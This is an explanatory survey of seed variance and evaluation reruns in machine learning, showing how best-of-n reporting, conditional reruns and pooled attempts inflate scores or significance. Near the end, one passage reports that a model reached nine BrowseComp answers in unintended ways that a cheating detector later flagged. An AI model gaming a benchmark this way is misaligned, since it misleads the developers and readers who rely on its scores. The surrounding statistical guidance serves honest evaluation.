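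The team tested two algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah. They averaged five runs for each setting they compared. They then trained TRPO ten times at its best settings with different seeds, divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. On Half-Cheetah the two average learning curves differed clearly, with a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there is no true difference. Here there was no true difference, since both groups used the same algorithm and settings. On Hopper the p-value was 0.18.

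Henderson and colleagues, a team that shared several members with the first, reported the same Half-Cheetah result and compared it with how published papers reported their runs. They named two papers that had kept only the top few of several runs: the 2016 paper on asynchronous training methods by Mnih and colleagues, and the 2017 paper that introduced the algorithm ACKTR. Other papers had averaged fewer than five runs. Even an average of five runs with none dropped could be nearly useless for comparing algorithms. On a walking task, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

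The p-value of 0.0016 is an average of tests along the learning curves for one random split of ten runs into two groups of five, out of 126 possible splits. The experiment shows that seeds alone can produce such a gap, but not how often they do. Someone free to choose the split, or which five runs to publish, could compare all 126 splits first.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often such false differences occur. In their opening example, "Algo1" and "Algo2" were the same implementation of DDPG, each run on Half-Cheetah with five seeds. Algo1 still scored higher, and two tests found the difference significant. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave a p-value of 0.031. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed runs, also found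 a significant difference.

The team then took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate of 5%. Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. Most five-seed comparisons of identical algorithms therefore don't produce a false positive, at least when the experimenter picks the seeds in advance and runs one test.

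A power analysis estimates the probability of the opposite error, missing a real difference. As an example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that adds random noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. In a pilot study with five seeds each, the mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905 (standard deviations 1,341 and 990), a gap of 1,382 points.

With *N* seeds per version, the standard error of the gap is

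√(1,341²/*N* + 990²/*N*)

which is 745 points for *N* = 5. If the true gap is 1,382, it is on average 1,382/745 = 1.85 standard errors wide. A one-sided Welch's test at the 5% level requires about 1.88 standard errors with so few runs. The expected result falls just short of that requirement, so the test would miss the difference about half the time (51%, by their calculation).

With ten seeds, the standard error falls to 527, so the expected gap rises to 2.62 standard errors. The gap needed for significance falls to about 1.74 standard errors, because ten runs give a better estimate of the spread. The probability of missing the difference is 19%, just under the conventional limit of 20%. The team ran ten seeds of each version and found a gap of 1,633 points, with a p-value of 0.0037. By the same method, a two-sided test, which suits an experimenter who does not know beforehand which version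 should win, would need about 13 seeds.

The weak point of this calculation is the pilot. A pilot of five runs tends to underestimate the standard deviation, sometimes badly. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the right number of seeds was 17, but an unlucky pilot would have suggested 7. They therefore advised at least 20 runs in the pilot, more seeds than the formula gives, and a significance level stricter than 5%. The assumed gap can also be too large. Researchers usually pursue an idea because its pilot looked good, so selection has already inflated the pilot's gap, and a seed count based on it will be too low.

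### Variation within one agent, and the Atari 100k reanalysis

A finished agent can also score differently each time it plays. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari video games, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the agents trained with one version of PPO averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of only 3.2, but their individual games covered nearly the whole range of scores possible in the first level. On Q\*bert, agents trained with A2C averaged 2,425 points, but their scores formed two clusters and few games ended near the average.

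A tester who selects the agent with the highest single score will tend to pick an erratic agent over a good one. Clary and colleagues recommended, among other corrections, having the chosen agent play new games and reporting those scores, which takes far less computation than training again.

The largest of these studies, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), examined Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most papers had used three or five runs. They averaged the scores for each game, scaled them so that a random player gets 0 and an average human 1, and reported the median across games. The team trained five published algorithms 100 times each on every game, then drew smaller sets of runs from these to see what a typical paper would have reported.

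Median scores across games varied so much that published rankings could be wrong. For example, the algorithm DER may well be better than OTR, although its reported score was lower. The median was also biased, because noise affects which game ends up in the middle. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. A reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly believed were enough. That many runs are rarely feasible, since even five runs on the 50 or more games of the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

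Reporting a maximum caused larger errors than using few runs. Some papers reported the best score reached at any point in training, or across several runs, and compared it with other papers' scores at the end of training. The papers on two algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, used a similar rule. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER did far better than CURL.

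They proposed three tools for researchers who can afford only three to ten runs per game:

- The interquartile mean pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs there are 130 scores, of which about 65 remain. A few spectacular games cannot dominate this average, as they can an ordinary mean, and it is much less noisy than the median.
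- A performance profile plots, for every score τ, the share of runs that scored higher. With *M* games, *N* runs and *x* as the score of one run on one game, the height of the curve is (1/*MN*) Σ 1[*x* > τ], where 1[…] counts 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.
- A stratified bootstrap interval redraws runs at random, with replacement, separately within each game, and recalculates the overall score thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. It was reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

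With these tools, the team found that most algorithms on another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating a method it was reported to outperform.

Because the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of runs, an algorithm can fail completely in all of them without lowering its score. The performance profile does show these failures, so researchers should report both. Tanaka and Mahmood add that a confidence interval measures how well researchers know the average. Its width shrinks towards zero as they add runs, even if a third of the runs keep failing. Interquartile means and performance profiles are now in common use. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), for example, reports both for the same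 26 games, though still from five seeds.

### Lucky seeds in supervised learning

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points, which many computer-vision researchers would treat as a publishable improvement. If accuracy were normally distributed, the best of 10,000 seeds would be expected to reach about 90.91%, or 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so chance is enough to explain the best result. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, the gap between the best and worst of 50 seeds was about half a point for each of three pretrained models.

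A researcher who tunes a model by trial and error and keeps whatever scores best is searching for a lucky seed without knowing it, because even a change that has no real effect changes the score at random. Few researchers would try 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard points out that major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, many of them tuned this way.

A seed might score well because it produced a better model, or because the model happened to suit the particular test images. Picard thought that some seeds were intrinsically better, since the spread in scores stayed the same after training had converged. To test this, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produce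 better models, the runs that do best on one half should also do well on the other.

Fully trained networks that scored well on the first half of the test set hardly did better than others on the second. If scores are normally distributed, the top quarter of runs on the first half should beat the average there by about 0.27 points. On the second half they beat it by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average. Each network missed a slightly different set of difficult images, almost as if by independent coin flips. Such coin flips would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, close to the actual 0.149. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

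He found important exceptions to the main result. Networks trained only briefly did differ in quality. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) is sometimes unstable, and fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT-Large also differed, though copies of the smaller BERT-Base did not. Runs also showed real differences when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

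Supervised learning can also be unstable. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained several forecasting methods 50 times on six datasets, drawing a new training sample each time. In the worst case, which involved a method that learns to predict its own margin of error and an intermediate amount of training data, a single run came within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time. Other methods became steadily more reliable with more data.

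### Correcting a best score for the number of runs

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, propose a correction for papers that report the best of several trained models. They object that papers usually leave out the number of runs, and that a best score cannot be refuted, because even if ten later attempts all do worse, it remains true that one model once reached it.

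Suppose one team trains its design 50 times and another trains a rival design twice. The first design averages 70 points and the second 71, both with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 50 runs is expected to score 74.5 and the best of two 72.1, so the worse design appears to win by more than two points. Expected best-out-of-*n* (Boo*ₙ*) corrects for this by comparing the best scores expected from the same number of runs. For *n* = 2, these are 71.1 and 72.1, so the better design leads.

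Calculating this does not require a normal distribution. A team that has made *m* runs, with *m* at least as large as *n*, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and computes

Boo*ₙ* = Σ [(*i*/*m*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*m*)ⁿ] *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th lowest score. The weight in brackets is the chance that *x*ᵢ is the highest of *n* scores drawn at random from the list. For scores of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 and *n* = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the result is 62.8. This method puts each score back before drawing the next, just like the plug-in estimate of pass@k, and has the same downward bias. Averaging the higher score over all ten distinct pairs gives 63.0.

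Developers normally choose a model by its score on validation data, which they set aside for such decisions, and then report its score on separate test data. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected test score is

μ + ρσ*c*

where μ and σ describe the test scores and *c* is the factor from the expected-maximum table. With ρ = 1 the whole gain carries over, and with ρ = 0 choosing a model by validation achieves nothing. Bajgar and colleagues found correlations near zero in some of their own experiments, which fits what Jordan later saw in image classifiers.

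An outsider therefore needs more than the published maximum. They need the number of runs and each run's score, or at least the scores' mean, spread and correlation with validation scores. The runs must also be independent. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* limits its best-of-*n* measure to cases where developers draw their settings at random, and says that the measure does not fully correct for tuning. If each run's settings depend on the previous run's result, there is no fixed distribution from which to take a best of *n*.

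### Seed variance in language models

Language-model developers rarely have enough runs for any of these methods. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes leading published work as using a 32-billion-parameter model, dozens of GPUs and two weeks of running time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) includes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. To measure chance variation, its team ran their training recipe three times and found a margin of ±0.02 on the level that performance would approach with unlimited compute.

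Several papers from 2026 include results from three seeds, and for mathematics the spread is mostly small. *QLPO* (2026) compares its method with GRPO, a common one, on the average of five benchmarks. Standard deviations between seeds were 0.4 to 0.7 points. QLPO's accuracy was higher by 0.3 points on one model and 0.4 on the other, too little to distinguish from chance, but it also shortened answers by 27% and 49%, which the choice of seed does not explain. *WinDOM* (2026), on models that locate items on a computer screen, reports ranges of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points on three tests. One likely reason the differences are small is that all runs start from the same trained model, whereas an Atari agent starts from random weights. Averaging over several benchmarks also cancels some noise.

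Running two methods on the same seeds can make a small experiment more informative. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) used seeds 0, 1 and 2 for both GRPO and its own method, VEPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations between seeds were 0.46 and 0.60 points. If the runs had been unrelated, the difference between the methods would have had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. The three differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.17. Seeds that worked well for one method apparently worked well for the other too, so the gain of about 2 points is convincing despite the small number of runs.

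Results vary more between seeds on harder tests and individual benchmarks. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes a variant of GRPO and uses seed 42 for its main experiment on AIME competition problems. With that seed, the new method was ahead by 1.0 point on pass@1 and 4.4 points on pass@256. The differences were −0.1 and +3.4 with seed 7, and −0.5 and +2.3 with seed 123. The pass@256 gain appeared with all three seeds, but the pass@1 gain averaged only 0.1 points, so a paper using seed 42 alone could have reported a pass@1 improvement that barely exists. The main seed gave the largest advantage on both measures, but this is not evidence of cherry-picking, because a seed picked in advance would give the largest of three gains a third of the time.

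The largest seed effect measured in these recent studies comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised examples to teach a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They had compared several training datasets for weeks before they repeated one configuration with two more seeds. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference they had interpreted was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

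The margin that papers usually report for a test of this size, about ±3.4 points, covers only the choice of 1,000 questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation from training at roughly twice as much. They also calculated how many seeds per configuration they would have needed, from

*n* ≥ 2[(1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the true difference. The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds, and one of 3.2 points about 40. Applied to QLPO's 0.3-point gain in accuracy, the same formula gives nearly 50 runs of each method.

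Three runs are weak evidence for the factor of two. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and two of the scores were almost identical. The lowest-scoring run omitted the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so its score partly reflects a failure to follow the format. A few seeds are likely to miss rare failures of this kind. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found two clusters of results. A statistical test could not detect them with five seeds, and they became visible only with the tenth.

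That study also disputes the emphasis on seeds. Its team collected three independent batches of training data and trained with the same eight seeds on each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, while most came from the batch of data and an unexplained remainder. The team advises controlling the data first. However, the seed figure probably understates how much a new seed can change a result, because it counts only effects that are consistent across batches. If a seed does unusually well on just one batch, that effect falls into the remainder, but a developer who retrains on the same data would still benefit from it.

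A developer can also choose which saved version of each run to report. *DyJR* (2026) describes choosing by benchmark score, with no separate validation data. In its comparison, the best version was always the last, so reporting the final version of every run would have given the same numbers. The paper still warns that this procedure can inflate scores in general, and that three runs give little information about variability.

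### A claim about a model and a claim about a method

A company that trains five models and releases the best one can fairly argue that its customers will use only that model. Bajgar and colleagues accept this argument where a developer can train several copies and discard the weak ones. The best seed's score can then accurately describe the released model, as in "This model solves 76% of the problems." A claim such as "Our training method adds 3 points" is different because it is a prediction about what will happen when someone trains again.

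Whether the score is true even of the model depends on why that seed won. Suppose the models' true abilities vary with variance *A*, and luck with the particular test questions adds variance *E*. If both are normal and the developer picks the model with the highest test score, the share of its lead that will remain on new questions is on average

*A* / (*A* + *E*)

If the scores of ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best run is expected to score 2.3 points above the average. How much of that lead is real depends on the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between the trained models. The expected real lead is about 0.1 points if that share is one twentieth, as for Jordan's image classifiers, and 2.1 points if it is 90%. When training is unstable, as with the pendulum task or BERT-Large, training several times and keeping the best result is good engineering.

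If test scores influenced the choice, the developer needs fresh test data. A game-playing agent can be tested on new games, but a language model needs new questions, because luck on the old ones helped it get chosen. If the developer chose by validation score and looked at the test only once, the test data are still fresh and the result needs no correction. New questions should also resemble the model's intended use, because Jordan's results imply that two copies with equal scores on familiar data can show a real difference in performance, not just chance variation, on data from another source.

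Fresh data can confirm that one company's best of 20 models beats a rival's only model, but not that the company's method is better, because the rival's method might have won with 20 tries. A laboratory that adopts the company's method gets an ordinary run, with whatever failure rate the method has. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends optimising the seed like any other setting. He calls it risky to fix a single seed for replicability, or to compare methods by varying only the seed, and found risky uses in more than half of 85 language-processing papers. His advice fits an exception that Henderson and colleagues allow for algorithms that explicitly include the choice of seed. The method is then "train *n* times and keep the best on validation data", its expected score is Boo*ₙ*, and a fair comparison gives every rival the same *n*.

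*Why2Speak* (2026) trained an agent under two reward schemes, with three seeds each, and measured how far the agent's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. Under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, the three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant when compared with that run's own controls, so each was a sound finding about that model. But no single run could support a conclusion about the reward scheme, because the sign of the effect changed between seeds.

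## Rerunning an evaluation and keeping the better score

A developer can raise a trained model's reported score by repeating the test and reporting the best result. If the model, prompt, tools and harness stay the same, any change in the score is due to chance. Repeating a test usually costs far less than repeating the training, and readers cannot tell from the published score whether anyone did it.

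### How a rerun inflates a score

The simplest method is to make several runs and publish the best one, which with two runs raises the reported score by 0.56 standard deviations on average. A tester can get a similar effect by stopping as soon as a score is good enough, or by looking for bugs only after a disappointing result.

To calculate the effect of the second habit, suppose a model's scores are normally distributed around a true average μ with standard deviation σ, and the tester expects to see μ. Half the time the first score is above μ, and the tester publishes it. These scores average 0.80σ above μ. The other half of the time the tester suspects a fault, runs the test again and publishes the better of the two scores, which averages 0.17σ above μ. Overall, the published score is 0.48σ too high on average, and the tester makes an average of 1.5 runs. This is 85% of the gain from always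 making two runs and keeping the better score, with half as many extra runs. The model scores higher than an equally good rival that gets only one run 65% of the time.

More generally, a tester who reruns whenever the first score is below μ + *t*σ, and keeps the better score, gains

φ(*t*)[1 − Φ(*t*)] + Φ(*t*√2)/√π

standard deviations, where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability used earlier. With *t* = 0 this gives 0.48. With *t* = −1 the tester reruns only very low scores, the ones that look most like a malfunction. This happens 16% of the time and still adds 0.25σ.

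| What the tester does | Average number of runs | Expected excess, in σ | In points, if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the first run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reruns if the score is below μ, publishes the average of both | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Reruns if the score is below μ, publishes the second run | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Reruns if the score is below μ, publishes the better run | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
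| Always makes two runs, publishes the better | 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Reruns until a score is above μ | 2 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Reruns until a score is above μ + σ | 6.3 | 1.53 | 2.3 |

A tester who discards a low first score and reports the second, whatever it is, still inflates the result by 0.40σ. Even reporting the average of both runs leaves a bias, because the tester reran the evaluation only when the first score was low.

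The last two rows show the effect of rerunning an evaluation until the score is good enough. If a rival's published score is one standard deviation above a model's true average, each run has a 16% chance of beating it, and about half of the testers who keep rerunning the evaluation will beat it within four runs.

These figures assume that the search for bugs finds nothing, but real harnesses contain faults. Some faults lower scores, such as a missing software library, and others raise them, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers. A team that investigates only low scores will repair the first kind and leave the second in place. Even if every repair is justified, the final score is still too high, and averaging more runs does not correct this.

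Outsiders rarely see scores change before publication, but they could see changes in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. Its hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points" and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can rerun evaluations very quickly and that doing so helps its marketing.

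The archived copies do not show how many runs OpenAI made. Some changes favoured competitors, including increases of 1.5 and 1.9 points for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark, which fits late corrections better than a steady search for flattering numbers. The coding revision was too small to mean anything. The 57.9% appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. For its own models on that test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, about ten times the size of the revision. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

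### How much a fixed model's score varies

Scores can vary much more on short tests than they did for Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents on 500 tasks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for nine models, each tested with 20 evaluation seeds. Pass@1 varied by up to 15% on the AIME'24 mathematics contest, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13% on AMC'23, which has 40. On a 30-question test, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

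The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says that most comparisons on AIME 2025 at the time used a single pass through its 30 questions. The report found high variance for every model and warned that even two separate sets of five runs might give different results.

Since then, some researchers have begun to average many more attempts. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averages eight attempts per question and repeats the procedure with three evaluation seeds. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the three averages were still 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024, and they ranged from 20.4% to 27.1% on HMMT, another contest. The averages across four contests varied less, from 34.0% to 35.3%. Pass@8, calculated from the same attempts, was less stable, with a four-contest average that ranged from 55.0% to 61.7%. A developer who reported the best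 seed instead of the worst would therefore gain 6.7 points on pass@8 but only 1.3 on average accuracy.

Anthropic also repeats its tests more than was usual in early 2025. For the Fable 5.1 card, it made 10 or 15 attempts at each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task and 16 at each problem in a physics benchmark. The tests remain small, with 66 and 71 tasks. Long tasks are expensive to write and run. On FrontierSWE v2, which has 34 tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours per task.

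How much a score varies also depends on the scoring method. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested ten language models five times each on 28 tasks that involve operating particle-physics software. The average score, which includes partial credit, had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The number of tasks passed varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 points out of 100, because one wrong field can turn a pass into a fail while barely changing the partial credit. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 82.5% gave the same result all five times.

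These repeats also allow a rough check for selection. Singh and Vempati had already chosen one run per model for their main results. If that run was typical, it had a one-in-three chance of scoring outside the range of the five repeats, because each of the six runs was equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. About three of the ten models should therefore have a published score outside the range. Three did, two above it and one below, so nothing suggests that Singh and Vempati picked flattering runs, though ten models are too few to rule out mild selection.

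Ratings based on rank can magnify small differences. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models three times each on the same eight contests from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and compared their Elo ratings. Elo ratings are used to predict how often one player will beat another. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 points in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. Its highest and lowest averages differed by 349 points, a gap at which the higher-rated player should win about 88% of the time. DeepSeek v3.1 varied by 215 points and Kimi K2 by only 29.

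The order of the models changed too. MiniMax-M2 was 467 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.1 in the first run and 97 behind in the third. The ratings are unstable partly because each contest has few problems. In one contest for top programmers, DeepSeek solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points.

### Noise between attempts and noise between tasks

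Repeating an evaluation reduces only what Wang calls prediction noise, the random variation between attempts, and not data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks in the test.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They used two prompts and made five attempts with each, for a total of 15,840. In their analysis, each problem has its own chance of success *p*. Let *B* be the variance of *p* between problems, and let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single attempt at a given problem. With *N* problems and *R* attempts at each, the variance of the score is

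(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

More attempts reduce *W*/*R* towards zero but leave *B* unchanged. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + *W*/*B*. This limit had a median of 1.34 across models and a maximum of 1.71. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest limit.

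The limit is low because most problems were either easy or very hard for a given model. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems. For the median model, going from one attempt to five narrows the interval by about 11%, while using five times as many problems would narrow it by 55%.

New problems can cost far more than new attempts, however. If writing and checking one costs *c*ₚ and one attempt costs *c*ᵍ, Zhou and colleagues calculate the most efficient number of attempts per problem as

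*R*\* = √(*W* *c*ₚ / *B* *c*ᵍ)

On their benchmark, repeating attempts is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts are best when it costs about 88 times as much. They also recommend two or three attempts on any benchmark, because a single run isn't enough to separate the two kinds of noise.

The figures of 14% and 23% apply to one benchmark at a sampling temperature of 0.3. Attempts usually vary more at higher temperatures and on benchmarks with more tasks of medium difficulty, and repetition helps more when they do.

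Anthropic found the same pattern in long scientific tasks. It made 700 to 840 attempts per model on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, but the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points. On two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Anthropic concluded that most of the uncertainty came from the tasks rather than from variation between runs.

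Choosing the best rerun raises a score only through the noise between attempts, so it gains little on a benchmark where a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. Averaging also reduces the gain. If each run's score is the average of ten passes through the test, σ shrinks by a factor of √10, and a conditional rerun that would have added 0.7 points adds 0.2.

### Why pooled reruns produce false significance

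Suppose one model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 50, and both give identical answers every time they are run. A standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.48, so the difference could easily be chance. If a tester runs both models ten times and counts 550 correct answers out of 1,000 against 500, the same test gives a p-value of 0.025. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, although the nine extra runs added no information.

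The test goes wrong because it treats 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 different questions. The second attempt at a question mostly repeats what the first revealed about its difficulty. If ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between problems, *B*/(*B* + *W*), then pooling *R* attempts makes a confidence interval too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (*R* − 1)ρ)

Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744, which gives a factor of 1.99 for five attempts. Estimating the factor directly by resampling the problems gave 2.05. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

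For someone who cares only about those 99 problems, the pooled interval is instead about twice as wide as it should be, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. In the 100-question example, the first model is better on those questions, but the reruns provide no evidence that it would be better on others.

The same mistake may affect published margins. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% ± 3.2. Terminal-Bench describes three trials on each of the 70 tasks. Treating these 210 trials as independent gives the same margin, since √(0.681 × 0.319/210) is 3.2 points. The formula also gives the listed margins for the next two models. Anthropic made more than three times as many attempts at the same tasks but reported larger margins of error, presumably because it included the variation between tasks.

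Anthropic's smaller standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 also match the pooled formula. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% in 990 attempts, for which the formula gives √(0.558 × 0.442/990), or 1.6 percentage points. With 66 tasks, an error that small would be right for new tasks only if all tasks were about equally hard for the model. Anthropic attributes the larger error on Terminal-Bench-Science to that benchmark's very easy and very hard tasks, but the use of different formulas may explain part of the difference.

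Knowing which noise applies can also show that a rerun doesn't explain the gap between two scores. Anthropic measured 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the leaderboard score is 40%. Both scores come from the same 70 tasks, so only noise between attempts matters, and the standard error of the gap is at most 3.9 points. The 12.6-point gap is more than three times that, so the two testers almost certainly used different setups.

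A better way to compare two models is to look at their results on each question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any remaining question. The 55-to-50 result could come from ten questions that only the first model solved and five that only the second solved. Equally good models would then give the first a lead at least this large 15% of the time. The same result could also come from five and none, in which case the chance is 3%.

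Kübler and colleagues developed the test to detect whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run reduces its accuracy. The original and compressed versions agree on most questions, so treating their scores as independent can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 and hide a real loss of accuracy. By comparing the two versions question by question, the team could detect a loss as small as 0.3%.

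McNemar's test is unreliable when reruns of the same questions are pooled. If ten repetitions all gave the same result, ten wins against five would become 100 against 50, and the p-value would fall from 0.15 to less than 0.0001. The tester can avoid this by averaging each model's attempts on each question, taking the difference between the two averages, and basing the test on the spread of those differences. 100 questions then count as 100 observations, however many attempts the tester makes.

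### When a rerun is legitimate

Developers sometimes have good reason to throw out a result. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluations. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, Astra's score is now 64.7, up from 63.4 in the launch announcement. The score of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at 60.5, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 to 4.2 points.

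OpenAI dated and labelled the change, and keeping the old score after finding that the test was set up wrongly would have misinformed readers. But OpenAI did not describe the fault in its note or explain what led anyone to look for it. The 1.3-point increase is also within the few points of noise that OpenAI describes as normal, so readers cannot tell how much of it came from the repair and how much from chance variation between runs. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have checked as carefully if the first score had been surprisingly high.

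A rerun is legitimate, rather than a form of selection, when the tester decides before seeing any scores which failures make an attempt invalid, then applies those criteria to every attempt, good or bad. Singh and Vempati treated server errors, exceeded quotas, timeouts, missing responses and crashes of the test software as invalid. They repeated such attempts, including four that a provider had rejected without producing any output, but never repeated a completed answer because of its content or score. One model reached its length limit in 20 of 140 responses, and they kept those results.

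Good criteria for dropping a task do not depend on how well a model did. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model must recreate an existing program, because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. Zhou and colleagues got no response to five requests to GPT-4.1, all about the same problem, so they removed that problem for all 16 models. This changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points.

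When a fault in an evaluation is discovered late, the fairest response is to rerun the test for every model, including those the fault did not affect. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, ranked seven models on 60 chip-design tasks and then discovered that a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer had cut off answers from three of them. At least one of the three had returned no usable code on as many as 22 tasks. Bhadra raised the limit to 16,384 tokens and reran all seven models. One model moved from fifth place to first, while the models that had never reached the old limit scored about the same.

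Rerunning only the three affected models would have given them a second chance at a high score that the others did not get. Rerunning the unaffected models also helped show whether other changes between the runs had affected the scores. Bhadra disclosed that the second run came eight days later and used a different build of the scoring software, an improved program for reading answers, and hosted models that their providers might have updated. The unaffected models' scores hardly changed, so these differences probably explain little of the rise in the winner's score.

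Correcting a grading fault may not require a rerun. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected a score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A better method of detecting cheating had flagged nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked those nine as wrong and left the other grades unchanged, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The model produced no new answers, so the change in score could not be due to luck in a second run. The fault had raised the score, so a developer that looked for faults only after disappointing results would probably have missed it. However, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the other single-agent scores still relied on the weaker check.

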